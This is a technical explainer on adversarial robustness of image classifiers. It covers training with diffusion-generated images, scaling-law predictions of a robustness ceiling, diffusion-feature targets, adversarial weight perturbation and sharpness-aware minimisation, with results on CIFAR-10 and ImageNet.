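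Gowal and colleagues attribute the benefit to coverage. A robust network has to classify correctly throughout the ball around each picture, and 50,000 training pictures leave large regions with no example nearby. Altered copies of training pictures do little to fill those regions. The team compared 10,000 new pictures from each method with the training pictures, the test pictures and each other, using the features of a standard image network. For blends of two training pictures, the nearest neighbour was a training picture in 90% of cases and a test picture in 4%. For DDPM samples, both shares were 29%, so the samples were no closer to the training pictures than to pictures the generator had never seen.

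They also proved that a network of unlimited capacity trained on generated images can become as robust as one trained on the true distribution, even if the generator is inaccurate. This requires that the labelling classifier is right on every realistic picture, that the generator never produces adversarial examples for that classifier, and that every kind of realistic picture has some chance of appearing. The last condition is very weak, since even uniform random noise has a tiny chance of producing a picture of a horse. The theorem assumes unlimited samples, so it does not explain why a million is enough in practice.

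Gowal and colleagues got more direct evidence from a very crude generator. For each class, they reduced the training pictures to 200 numbers each, fitted a Gaussian distribution to those numbers, and drew 100,000 samples. Adding the resulting extremely blurred pictures raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.4% to 55.4%. The exact gain is uncertain, because the baseline varied by about 0.4 points between runs and 55.4% was the best result from several mixing ratios. But every ratio from 50% to 90% real pictures helped. DDPM samples raised the same network to 60.7%, so most of the gain depends on how much the generator has learned about pictures.

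A generator can help a network make better use of a small dataset, but it doesn't replace the new information in a larger one. Wang and colleagues tested this with TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 of its classes. Robust accuracy was 21.6% without generated images, 23.4% with a generator trained on TinyImageNet's training set, and 31.3% with one trained on all of ImageNet. The last two runs used different mixing ratios, but that is unlikely to explain an eight-point difference.

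### What makes a generator useful

A generator's quality is usually measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images. A lower FID means that the two sets are more alike. Wang and colleagues varied the quality of EDM's images by changing the number of denoising steps. Five steps gave an FID of 35.5 and a robust accuracy of 57.8%. Ten steps gave 2.5 and 62.8%, and twenty gave 1.8 and 63.4%. Using more than twenty steps did not help. Training with even the five-step images worked better than training with no generated images.

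FID misses some differences that affect robustness. In tests by Gowal and colleagues, StyleGAN2, a different type of generator from DDPM, had a lower FID (2.6 compared with 3.2), but its samples gave 58.2% robust accuracy, compared with 60.7% for DDPM's. StyleGAN2's samples were slightly closer to the training pictures than to the test pictures, a sign of mild memorisation.

A generator can also produce pictures that are too similar to one another. Gowal and colleagues trained one network only on samples from BigGAN, an older generator. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures was 43.3%, about 52 points lower than on new BigGAN samples. A network trained only on DDPM samples reached 58.4% on the test pictures, six points lower than on new DDPM samples. A network trained only on real pictures reached 54.4% on the test pictures.

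Errors in the pseudo-labels did less harm than poor samples. A WRN-28-10 trained with DDPM images still reached 58.2% when the classifier that labelled them was only 74.5% accurate. This agrees with what Uesato and colleagues found for real unlabelled images.

Small networks may be unable to use the extra images. On ImageNet with an attack size of 4/255, adding five million generated images raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-152 from 44.4% to 45.3%, but the smaller ResNet-50 gained only 0.2 points.

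### Scaling and its predicted ceiling

If more pictures, better generators and larger networks all help, the obvious question is how far they can go together. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained Wide ResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on between 5 and 100 million generated CIFAR-10 pictures. The pictures came in seven levels of quality, and almost every run used each picture only once. They fitted the TRADES loss on attacked test pictures with a formula that can be written as

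$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B\,(1+F)^{p}}{D^{b}}+E\,(1+F)^{q},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training pictures, $F$ is the FID, and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger network reduces the first term and more pictures reduce the second. The third term depends only on the generator, and even a perfect one cannot bring it below $E$. The formula also predicted the loss well for two levels of quality that they had left out of the fit.

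Training takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of images drawn during training. The fitted formula implies that extra compute should be split about equally between a larger network and more images, and that the earlier record network, the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues, was too large for the compute used to train it. It trained on 100 million draws, using about $2.1\times10^{20}$ operations. With the same number of operations, a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters can train on about 340 million draws. Bartoldson and colleagues trained this smaller network with that much compute and got 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the WRN-70-16.

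With more than $10^{21}$ operations, a WRN-94-16 reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% standard accuracy. It trained on 500 million samples, with one real image for every seven generated ones. Another network reached 71.7% robust accuracy after training only on generated images. Real images are therefore no longer essential in the final stage, although the generator still has to learn from them.

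The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off at about 90% even with a perfect generator, unlimited images and a network of unlimited size. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many as for the best network so far. Both figures are extrapolated far beyond the data, since no generator in the study had an FID below 1.65 and the fit covers only Wide ResNets trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10. The prediction that further scaling will bring slow progress is much more reliable than the 90% figure.

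Bartoldson and colleagues then examined whether the attacked pictures themselves could explain the ceiling. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong, and on average they got 64% right. If people would get the other 7,371 right, human accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The close match is probably partly luck. Three people from the research team are a very small sample. The attack also targeted the network, so a picture designed to fool people might fool them more often. People's accuracy on the unmodified versions was 89%, about 25 points higher than on the modified ones, so nearly a third of the errors behind the 90.5% would probably have occurred without any attack.

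The individual pictures are stronger evidence that the test itself has a limit. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of four judges (the three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The attack changed one picture of a horse so much that people no longer called it a horse.

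A very robust network is hard to fool, so the attack sometimes succeeds only by making the picture look like something else. These invalid pictures may account for up to seven points of the best network's 20-point accuracy gap. With them removed, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5% and the estimated human accuracy was 96.5%.

### Using the generator's internal features

A diffusion model has to recognise what is in a noisy picture to clean it, so its internal features may also be useful for classification. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) tried to get robustness from these features without adversarial training. They added noise to each picture, passed it through a frozen diffusion model that had learned without labels, and trained only a small classifier on the resulting features. They reported up to 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack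 using very little compute, but did not claim to match adversarial training.

That figure can't be an accurate measure of robustness. The same classifier scored 39% under a 20-step PGD attack and 44% under a self-adjusting version of PGD like the ones in AutoAttack. AutoAttack should never give a higher accuracy than one of its own parts. The likely cause is the random noise, which changes each time the classifier runs, so an attack that succeeds on one run can fail on the next.

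Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, repeated the test on another of these classifiers with an attack that averages the gradient over many random draws. Its accuracy fell from the reported 46.0% to 17.3%. They also found that, with the noise held fixed, diffusion features resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network's features but still needed adversarial training to be competitive.

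Huang and colleagues therefore used the features as an extra target during adversarial training. For each training picture, they add a little noise to the unattacked version, run it through the frozen diffusion model, and record its features $r(x)$. The classifier sees the attacked picture $x'$, and a small network $h$ converts its features $f(x')$ into the same form. The loss is

$$L_{\text{AT}}-\lambda\,\cos\!\big(h(f(x')),\,r(x)\big),$$

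where $L_{\text{AT}}$ is the usual adversarial loss, $\cos$ measures how closely the two sets of features point in the same direction, and $\lambda=1.2$. This trains the classifier to describe an attacked picture in the way that the diffusion model describes the original. Training on CIFAR-10 takes about 4% longer. The finished classifier runs without the diffusion model, so there is no random noise to interfere with testing.

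Diffusion features helped most when there were no generated images, raising a WRN-34-10's robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7% and its standard accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2%. With a million generated images, the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 rose from 63.4% to 64.1%, and with 20 million it rose from 67.3% to 67.9%. The 0.7-point gain at one million is real but small, since Wang and colleagues had already reached 64.0% by training for twice as long with larger batches. Generated images and diffusion features both transfer what the diffusion model has learned, which may be why the features add less once there are many images.

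The features seem to be useful because of how the diffusion model was trained. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with features from a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy fell to 62.6%, lower than with no extra target.

### The highest reported accuracies

In February 2026, Huang and colleagues reported that their best CIFAR-10 network fell just short of the 73.7% that Bartoldson and colleagues had reached in 2024, but used far fewer generated images. The network is a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. The figures below may no longer be records, as RobustBench still accepts new entries.

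| Dataset and attack size | Network | Generated pictures | Computation | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | over $10^{21}$ operations | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-B/2 | 50 million | about 67 hours on four H100s | 95.1% | 72.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | about 33 hours on four H100s | 76.3% | 56.4% |

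The hours are estimates based on the training times per epoch that Huang and colleagues report, and they exclude the time needed to train the generator and produce the images.

The ImageNet result is well above the 45.3% of Gowal and colleagues, but much of the difference comes from things other than the generated images. ConvNeXt-B is a newer design, and Huang and colleagues started from a copy pretrained on other images with DINOv3, a method that needs no labels. Their own comparisons separate the effects better. Adversarial training from this starting point gave 49.4% robust accuracy. Adding only the diffusion features raised it to 51.8%, adding only the generated images raised it to 54.3%, and adding both raised it to 56.4%.

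## Perturbing the weights during training

Unlike the use of collected or generated images, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) leaves the training data unchanged and alters how each update works. Ordinary adversarial training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on attacked training images. AWP adjusts them so that this loss stays low even after a small shift of the weights in the most harmful direction. Dongxian Wu, Shu-Tao Xia and Yisen Wang proposed it in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, and in 2025 Wei and colleagues still listed it among the remedies for robust overfitting.

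### The objective

Let $\mathbf w$ stand for all the network's weights (called $\theta$ in the earlier formulas) and $L_{\text{AT}}(\mathbf w)$ for its average loss on attacked training pictures. Adding a shift $\mathbf v$ to the weights changes this loss by $L_{\text{AT}}(\mathbf w+\mathbf v)-L_{\text{AT}}(\mathbf w)$. If this difference is large for a small $\mathbf v$, the loss landscape around $\mathbf w$ is steep. To penalise steepness, Wu and colleagues add the difference to the loss:

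$$L_{\text{AT}}(\mathbf w)+\big[L_{\text{AT}}(\mathbf w+\mathbf v)-L_{\text{AT}}(\mathbf w)\big]=L_{\text{AT}}(\mathbf w+\mathbf v).$$

The first and last terms on the left cancel, so the penalised loss is just the loss at the shifted weights. Taking the worst shift within a limit gives the AWP objective,

$$\min_{\mathbf w}\;\max_{\|\mathbf v_l\|\le\gamma\|\mathbf w_l\|}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{x_i'\in B(x_i)}\ell\big(f_{\mathbf w+\mathbf v}(x_i'),y_i\big),$$

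where $\mathbf w_l$ and $\mathbf v_l$ are the weights of layer $l$ and their shift, $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector, $\ell$ is the loss on one picture, and $\gamma$ sets the largest shift as a fraction of the layer's own weights.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* objected that training could shrink the bracketed difference simply by raising $L_{\text{AT}}(\mathbf w)$, which would make the landscape look flatter without improving the network. But raising $L_{\text{AT}}(\mathbf w)$ doesn't lower the full objective, because the term cancels and leaves only the worst-case loss. Since a shift of zero is within the limit, the worst-case loss can never be lower than $L_{\text{AT}}(\mathbf w)$, so making it small also makes the ordinary adversarial loss small.

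### Why the limit is relative and the shift is shared

The limit on the shift is relative because the absolute size of a layer's weights often means little. Many networks use the ReLU function between layers, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's output the same.

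Suppose both layers have weights of length 10, and a fixed limit allows a shift of 0.05 in each, or 0.5%. After the rescaling, the lengths are 100 and 1, so the same shift is 0.05% of the first layer and 5% of the second. A fixed limit could therefore make the same classifier look flat or steep depending on a rescaling that doesn't affect its predictions. With $\gamma=0.005$, the relative limit becomes 0.5 in the first layer and 0.005 in the second, and these shifts change the outputs exactly as much as the 0.05 shifts did before the rescaling. Layers also differ in scale for other reasons, so no single fixed limit would suit them all.

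A relative limit still assumes that the same fraction is right for every layer. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the effect of weight perturbation in different layers as rarely explored, so there is little evidence on whether this assumption holds.

Each picture has its own perturbation because an attacker can alter each one separately. But all the pictures pass through the same weights, so the weights get a single shift, the one that most raises the average loss. Suppose one shift raises the loss on one picture from 1 to 2 and lowers the loss on another from 1 to 0.5, while the opposite shift does the reverse. Either shift gives an average loss of 1.25. Using a different shift for each picture would give an average of 2, but no single network has that loss.

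In practice, AWP computes the shift from one batch of pictures at a time instead of the whole training set. Computing a separate shift for each picture would take much longer, because the pictures in a batch could no longer go through the network together. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (2021) gives this as the reason a closely related method uses one shift per batch.

### One update, step by step

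With the default settings, an update has four steps:

1. Attack every picture in the batch with ten-step PGD, using the current weights $\mathbf w$.
2. Compute the gradient $\mathbf g$ of the average loss on the attacked pictures with respect to the weights. In each layer, set
$$\mathbf v_l=\gamma\,\|\mathbf w_l\|\,\frac{\mathbf g_l}{\|\mathbf g_l\|}.$$
3. Add $\mathbf v$ to the weights and compute the gradient again, on the same attacked pictures.
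4. Subtract $\mathbf v$ to return to $\mathbf w$, and update the weights from there with the gradient from step 3.

Dividing by $\|\mathbf g_l\|$ keeps only the direction of the gradient, so every layer moves by the largest amount allowed. With several smaller steps, the total shift could exceed the limit, and a projection would then shorten it, as in PGD.

If $\eta$ is the learning rate, the last two steps amount to

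$$\mathbf w\leftarrow(\mathbf w+\mathbf v)-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{AT}}(\mathbf w+\mathbf v)-\mathbf v=\mathbf w-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{AT}}(\mathbf w+\mathbf v).$$

The shift cancels out of the weights and affects only the weights at which training computes the gradient. The finished network contains no perturbation, so it runs as fast as any other network of the same design.

A loss with two weights, $L(a,b)=\tfrac12ab^2$ with $a$ positive, can illustrate why a gradient from a nearby point should lead to flatter regions. This loss forms a valley, with a floor of zero loss along $b=0$. The curvature across the valley is $a$, so the walls become less steep as $a$ gets smaller.

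Suppose training has reached $a=400$ and $b=0.001$, close to the floor. The gradient is 0.4 along $b$ and only 0.0000005 along $a$, so ordinary training reaches the floor and stays near $a=400$. AWP first shifts the weights uphill by 0.05, almost entirely along $b$, to $b=0.051$. There the gradient along $a$ is 0.0013, about 2,600 times as large, and it always points towards larger $a$, so each update makes $a$ smaller. The gradient along $b$ also grows, but it changes sign whenever $b$ crosses the floor, so those updates largely cancel. Over many updates, the weights move along the floor to where the valley is wider.

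The same thing happens approximately in general. For a small shift of fixed length $s$ along the gradient, the gradient at the shifted weights is close to the gradient of

$$L_{\text{AT}}(\mathbf w)+s\,\|\nabla L_{\text{AT}}(\mathbf w)\|.$$

AWP therefore adds a penalty on the length of the gradient, which is large where a small step can raise the loss quickly.

### How much a small shift can do

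Consider a layer whose weights have length 10. With $\gamma=0.005$, the shift can be at most 0.05 long, which seems too small to matter. For a shift of length $s$ along the gradient, the loss rises by about

$$s\,\|\mathbf g\|+\tfrac12ks^2,$$

where $k$ is the curvature in that direction. Near the bottom of a valley the first term is small. If $k=400$, the second term is $\tfrac12\times400\times0.05^2=0.5$. A rise of 0.5 in the cross-entropy on a picture cuts the probability of the correct class by about 40%, for example from 0.80 to 0.49.

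A random shift of the same length would barely raise the loss if most directions are flat. Suppose the layer has a million weights and the loss curves in only one direction. On average, a random shift's squared length is spread evenly over all directions, so only a millionth of it lies along the curved one, and the expected rise in loss is 0.0000005. To raise the loss by 0.5 on average, the random shift would have to be 1,000 times as long, giving it a length of 50, five times that of the layer's weights.

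### What it costs

Adversarial training with ten-step PGD makes eleven passes forward and back through the network per update, ten for the attack and one for the gradient that updates the weights. AWP adds a twelfth pass to find the shift in the weights. This increases computation by 9%, close to the extra training time of about 8% that Wu and colleagues report.

Two reviewers of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* expected AWP to at least double training time, and one still wanted measured running times after reading the authors' reply. AWP would double the time of ordinary training, where an update takes one pass and perturbing the weights adds another. In adversarial training, the attack already takes most of the time, so the relative increase depends on the attack. With a one-step attack, AWP would add 50%.

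The procedure takes two shortcuts to keep the amount of computation this low. It finds the shift with a single step, and it attacks the pictures only once, at the original weights. The attacked pictures are therefore not quite the worst ones for the shifted network, so step 3 slightly underestimates the worst-case loss. An exact solution would repeat the attack at $\mathbf w+\mathbf v$, recompute the shift, and continue until neither the pictures nor the shift changed.

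Wu and colleagues tested whether these shortcuts matter. Finding the shift in five or ten steps took 16 or 21 passes per update and gave almost the same robust accuracy as one step. Alternating two or three times between attacking the pictures and finding the shift took 23 or 34 passes and brought only small improvements. A single step is good enough, at least at the shift sizes they used.

### Results without extra images

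The main comparison uses a PreAct ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs, with and without AWP. The table gives robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, averaged over five runs. The $\ell_\infty$ attacks have size 8/255, and the $\ell_2$ attacks have length 128/255, or about 0.5.

| Dataset and attack | AT, best | AWP, best | AT, end of training | AWP, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ | 53.36% | 59.12% | 44.49% | 55.87% |
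| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 52.79% | 55.39% | 44.44% | 54.73% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 27.22% | 30.71% | 20.82% | 30.28% |
| SVHN, $\ell_2$ | 66.87% | 72.57% | 65.03% | 67.73% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 69.15% | 72.69% | 65.93% | 72.08% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ | 41.33% | 45.60% | 35.27% | 44.66% |

On CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ attack, AWP raises robust accuracy at the end of training by 10.3 points. But plain adversarial training had already reached 52.79% earlier in the run, so keeping its best checkpoint gives 8.4 of those points, or 81% of the gain, with no extra computation. The fair comparison is between the two methods' best checkpoints, where AWP is 2.6 points ahead. Under the same type of attack, early stopping accounts for 78% of the gain on SVHN and 68% on CIFAR-100.

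A gain of 2.6 points over early stopping is still unusual. Wu and colleagues also repeated the two weight penalties, the masking and the blending that Rice and colleagues had tried. The best checkpoints from these methods reached 51.6% to 52.9%, no better than plain adversarial training given the variation between runs. All four methods reduced the late fall in robust accuracy, but only AWP also raised the peak.

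AWP makes the choice of checkpoint much less important on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy falls by less than one point after its peak. On SVHN, robust accuracy still falls by 3.3 points under $\ell_\infty$ attack and by 4.8 points under $\ell_2$ attack, compared with 1.8 points for plain adversarial training under $\ell_2$. AWP ends higher than plain adversarial training under both attacks because its peak is higher. But it does not remove robust overfitting everywhere, so holding back some images to choose a checkpoint is still worthwhile.

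On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose but standard accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.0% at the best checkpoints. The gap between standard and robust accuracy shrank from 32.8 points to 26.6, and more than half of that change came from the fall in standard accuracy. On CIFAR-100, standard accuracy fell less, from 56.3% to 54.2%. On SVHN, and on all three datasets under $\ell_2$ attack, AWP raised both standard and robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues suggest that the $\ell_\infty$ attack on natural images is a harder problem, so the trade-off between the two accuracies matters more there.

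### Larger networks and stronger attacks

A second set of experiments used a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with $\gamma=0.005$, and tested the networks with AutoAttack. It also combined AWP with other training losses. The same four steps work with any adversarial loss. For TRADES, the attack maximises the KL term, and the shift and the update both use the full TRADES loss. MART is a similar loss that gives more weight to stability on pictures where the network assigns the correct class a low probability.

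| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust, 20-step PGD | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 86.07% | 56.10% | 52.60% |
| AT with AWP | 85.57% | 58.14% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 56.33% | 53.08% |
| TRADES with AWP | 85.36% | 59.27% | 56.17% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 51.10% |
| MART with AWP | 84.43% | 60.68% | 54.23% |

Under AutoAttack, AWP adds 1.4 points to plain adversarial training and 3.1 points to both TRADES and MART. The gain for plain adversarial training is smaller than the 2.0 points under PGD, but the gains for the other two losses are slightly larger than under PGD. A method that only made gradients harder to follow would not show this pattern. AWP also raises accuracy for all three losses under SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs alone. With TRADES, for example, accuracy rises from 61.1% to 63.9%.

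TRADES with AWP gained 0.7 points of standard accuracy as well as the 3.1 points of robust accuracy, so the gap between the two narrowed only because the network became more robust. Plain adversarial training lost 0.5 points of standard accuracy, far less than the 3.6 points on the smaller network. The larger network may have more capacity to be both accurate and robust, but the difference could also come from a different $\gamma$.

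The reported settings do not resolve this. Wu and colleagues give $\gamma=0.01$ for the comparison across datasets and $\gamma=0.005$ for the comparison with other regularisation methods, but both comparisons list the same CIFAR-10 results, 55.39% at the best checkpoint and 54.73% at the end, with identical standard deviations. These results almost certainly come from the same five runs, so one of the two stated values is probably wrong.

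The AutoAttack comparison has weaknesses too. The baseline figures for TRADES and MART come from AutoAttack's public leaderboard, and the original networks tested there may have been trained on a different schedule, which could account for part of the 3.1-point gain. The schedule is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since the gains under PGD were similar. Each figure for AWP is also the highest that any checkpoint reached against that attack on the test set. Choosing checkpoints this way made little difference in the experiments of Rice and colleagues.

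### How large the shift should be

When Wu and colleagues varied $\gamma$ on the smaller network, AWP clearly improved both plain adversarial training and TRADES for values between 0.001 and 0.005. In another comparison, they report a useful range of 0.001 to 0.01 for plain adversarial training. The best value differed between the two losses, but the ranges overlapped, so a value that works for one is a reasonable starting point for the other. Measuring the shift with the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of absolute values) instead of the usual Euclidean length made almost no difference.

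The method fails at $\gamma=0.02$. The loss landscape is flattest and the robust generalisation gap is smallest at this value, but robust accuracy drops on both the training and test images. A reviewer of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* had worried that a network might struggle to learn at all if its weights kept moving in the worst direction, and this is roughly what happens when the shift is too large.

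The useful range is narrow because the rise in loss grows with the square of the shift. In the layer with curvature 400, the second-order rise depends on $\gamma$ as follows.

| $\gamma$ | Length of the shift | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 8 |

At $\gamma=0.001$ the shift barely changes the loss, so it has little effect on training. At $\gamma=0.02$ the shifted network's loss would be far above 2.3, the cross-entropy loss of a network that gives ten classes equal probability, and its gradient would be of little use for improving the original network. The table is only a rough guide, because a quadratic formula is unreliable for such large changes and the curvature falls as AWP flattens the loss landscape.

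Robust accuracy on held-back images is the right basis for choosing $\gamma$. The robust generalisation gap is a poor one because it can be smaller in a worse network. If robust accuracy on the training images is much lower than with plain adversarial training, the shift is probably too large. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) proposes a later variant, motivated by the related concern that an unregulated worst-case shift can itself undermine robustness.

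### Random shifts

Shifting the weights randomly would be a simpler way to try to flatten the loss around them than using a worst-case shift, since it needs no extra gradient computation. Wu and colleagues compared the two, with random shifts of up to twice the norm of the weights.

In a network that had already gone through plain adversarial training, a worst-case weight shift with $\gamma=0.005$ greatly raised the adversarial loss. Random shifts had no obvious effect until $\gamma=1$, where the shift is as long as the weights themselves. Training networks with random shifts flattened the loss landscape only from about $\gamma=0.6$, and it took $\gamma=1$ to make it about as flat as AWP did with $\gamma=0.005$.

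The random shift therefore had to be 200 times as long as the worst-case one. In the simple model, where some directions are equally steep and the rest are flat, this ratio would correspond to about one steep direction in $200^2=40{,}000$. The loss of a real network is not quadratic over such distances, so this estimate is little more than confirmation that steep directions are rare.

Random shifts did not improve robust test accuracy at any size. Accuracy stayed almost unchanged up to $\gamma=0.3$ and began to fall from 0.6, because such large shifts made the network hard to train and greatly reduced its robust accuracy on the training images. A random shift large enough to move the weights far along the few steep directions also changes them a great deal in all the others, whereas a worst-case shift can move them along the steep directions without doing so.

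### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The step AWP takes on the weights is not specific to adversarial training. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced nearly the same step for ordinary training, a few months after AWP. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) solves

$$\min_{\mathbf w}\;\max_{\|\mathbf v\|\le\rho}L(\mathbf w+\mathbf v)+\lambda\|\mathbf w\|^2,$$

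where $L$ is the loss on unmodified pictures, $\rho$ is the largest shift, and the last term is the usual penalty on large weights. The shift is $\rho\,\mathbf g/\|\mathbf g\|$, and the update uses the gradient at the shifted weights, as in AWP.

SAM limits the shift to one fixed length for the whole network, while AWP sets a separate limit for each layer. The rescaling problem therefore applies to SAM, and the layers with the largest gradients receive most of its shift. A good default for SAM's length is $\rho=0.05$. Each SAM update takes two passes instead of one, which doubles the computation of ordinary training.

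To compensate, Foret and colleagues trained the ordinary CIFAR runs for up to twice as many epochs and kept the better result. SAM still reduced the error of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6% in their strongest setting. On ImageNet, the error of a ResNet-101 rose from 20.9% at 200 epochs to 22.3% at 400 with ordinary training, but continued to fall with SAM, from 19.4% to 19.0%. The rise resembles a mild form of robust overfitting on unmodified images, and the remedy is similar.

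Foret and colleagues also measured curvature directly. For a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the largest curvature in any direction was about 24 with ordinary training and 1.0 with SAM. Neither SAM nor adversarial weight perturbation accounts for how the shift depends on the weights. When Foret and colleagues included that dependence in a first experiment, the results got worse, and they could not explain why.

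When Foret and colleagues split each batch into smaller groups for SAM and computed a separate shift for each group, test error tended to fall. Sharing one shift across the full batch may therefore be convenient for computation but not best for accuracy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* proposes a compromise that takes less computation than computing separate shifts. It gives the pictures in a batch different weights before computing one shared shift. AWP also uses one shift per batch, but these results come from ordinary training, so they do not show that smaller groups would make AWP more robust.

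SAM also helps when training labels are wrong, as some pseudo-labels are. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels flipped at random, a ResNet-32 reached 68.8% standard accuracy with ordinary training and 93.4% with SAM. Memorising individual wrong labels probably requires finely tuned weights, which SAM's perturbations disturb. SAM may help less with real pseudo-labels, because a teacher's mistakes are systematic rather than random.

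SAM perturbs weights rather than inputs, but it also makes a network somewhat more robust to adversarial inputs. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports higher robust accuracy from SAM than from ordinary training under $\ell_2$ attacks of length 32/255, a quarter of the length used in the AWP experiments. The proposed explanation is that both SAM and adversarial training discourage the network from relying on features that a small change can reverse. The link is simplest in a linear classifier, where the score is a product of weights and inputs, so perturbing either one changes it.

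SAM improves robustness much less than adversarial training does. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2023) finds that SAM needs a larger perturbation to approach the robustness of adversarial training, and that a large gap remains. A weight shift shared by all the images cannot replace an attack designed for each one, so AWP combines the two.

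## Whether flatness explains the gain

Wu and colleagues attribute AWP's gain to the flatness of the loss landscape. Training finds weights at which the loss on attacked training pictures is low, but the loss on attacked test pictures has its minima at slightly different weights. Where the landscape is flat, this shift raises the test loss only a little. Suppose the two minima are 0.05 apart. With a curvature of 400, the test loss at the training minimum is 0.5 above its own minimum, and with a curvature of 40 it is only 0.05 above. Flatness is still the usual explanation of the method, for instance in *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026).

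AWP flattens the loss and raises robust accuracy, but it could raise accuracy for another reason and flatten the loss as a side effect.

### Plotting the landscape

To plot the landscape, Wu and colleagues draw a random direction $\mathbf d$ in the space of weights and rescale each filter in it (a group of weights that detects one pattern) to the length of the same filter in the network. They then plot

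$$g(\alpha)=L_{\text{AT}}(\mathbf w+\alpha\mathbf d)$$

against $\alpha$. A flat landscape gives a nearly level curve. Ten different random directions gave similar curves.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* generates new attacks on the images at every value of $\alpha$, because a perturbation designed for one set of weights can be a poor attack on another. For example, if a linear classifier has weights $(1,\,0.1)$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the worst attack on a positive input subtracts 0.5 from both coordinates and lowers the score by 0.55. If the weights then shift to $(1,\,-0.2)$, the same perturbation lowers the score by only 0.40, but subtracting 0.5 from the first coordinate and adding 0.5 to the second lowers it by 0.60. The paper argues that two earlier groups found no clear link between flatness and robust generalisation because they used fixed attacks.

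### Flatness and the generalisation gap

When measured with fresh attacks, flatness closely tracks the robust generalisation gap. In plain adversarial training of a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gap was small and the loss landscape flat until robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, after which the gap widened and the landscape became steeper. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern with two other network designs, on SVHN and CIFAR-100, under $\ell_2$ attacks and with smoother learning-rate schedules.

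The pattern also held between methods. TRADES, MART, robust self-training and early stopping all had flatter landscapes and smaller gaps than plain adversarial training run to the end, and ranking the methods by flatness gave the same order as ranking them by gap. Raising $\gamma$ in AWP progressively flattened the landscape and narrowed the gap. This is the best evidence of the three that flatness affects the gap, because the experimenters changed the flatness deliberately.

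The early-stopped network had the flattest loss landscape and the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but not the highest robust test accuracy. Wu and colleagues reply that flatness helps only if the network also does well on attacked training images. That is reasonable, but it considerably weakens the claim that flatness explains the gain.

Their largest random weight shifts are harder to reconcile with the claim, because they flattened the landscape about as much as AWP did but lowered robust test accuracy. Flatness along random directions, which is what the plots show, is therefore not enough to improve robust accuracy.

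### Measuring flatness

Plots are also hard to compare by eye. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured flatness with two numbers instead. Both measure the rise in robust loss (the cross-entropy on attacked pictures) when the weights shift by at most a fraction $\xi$ of each layer's length, so a lower number means a flatter landscape. The average-case number uses ten random shifts with $\xi=0.5$. The worst-case number uses the most harmful shift they could find with $\xi=0.00075$, less than a sixth of AWP's usual $\gamma$. They recomputed the attack for every shift.

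Because the limits are relative, rescaling a network's weights without changing its predictions leaves both numbers unchanged. The largest curvature in any direction can change. It was 1,990 for one adversarially trained network, but 505 and 7,936 for two rescaled copies that make identical predictions.

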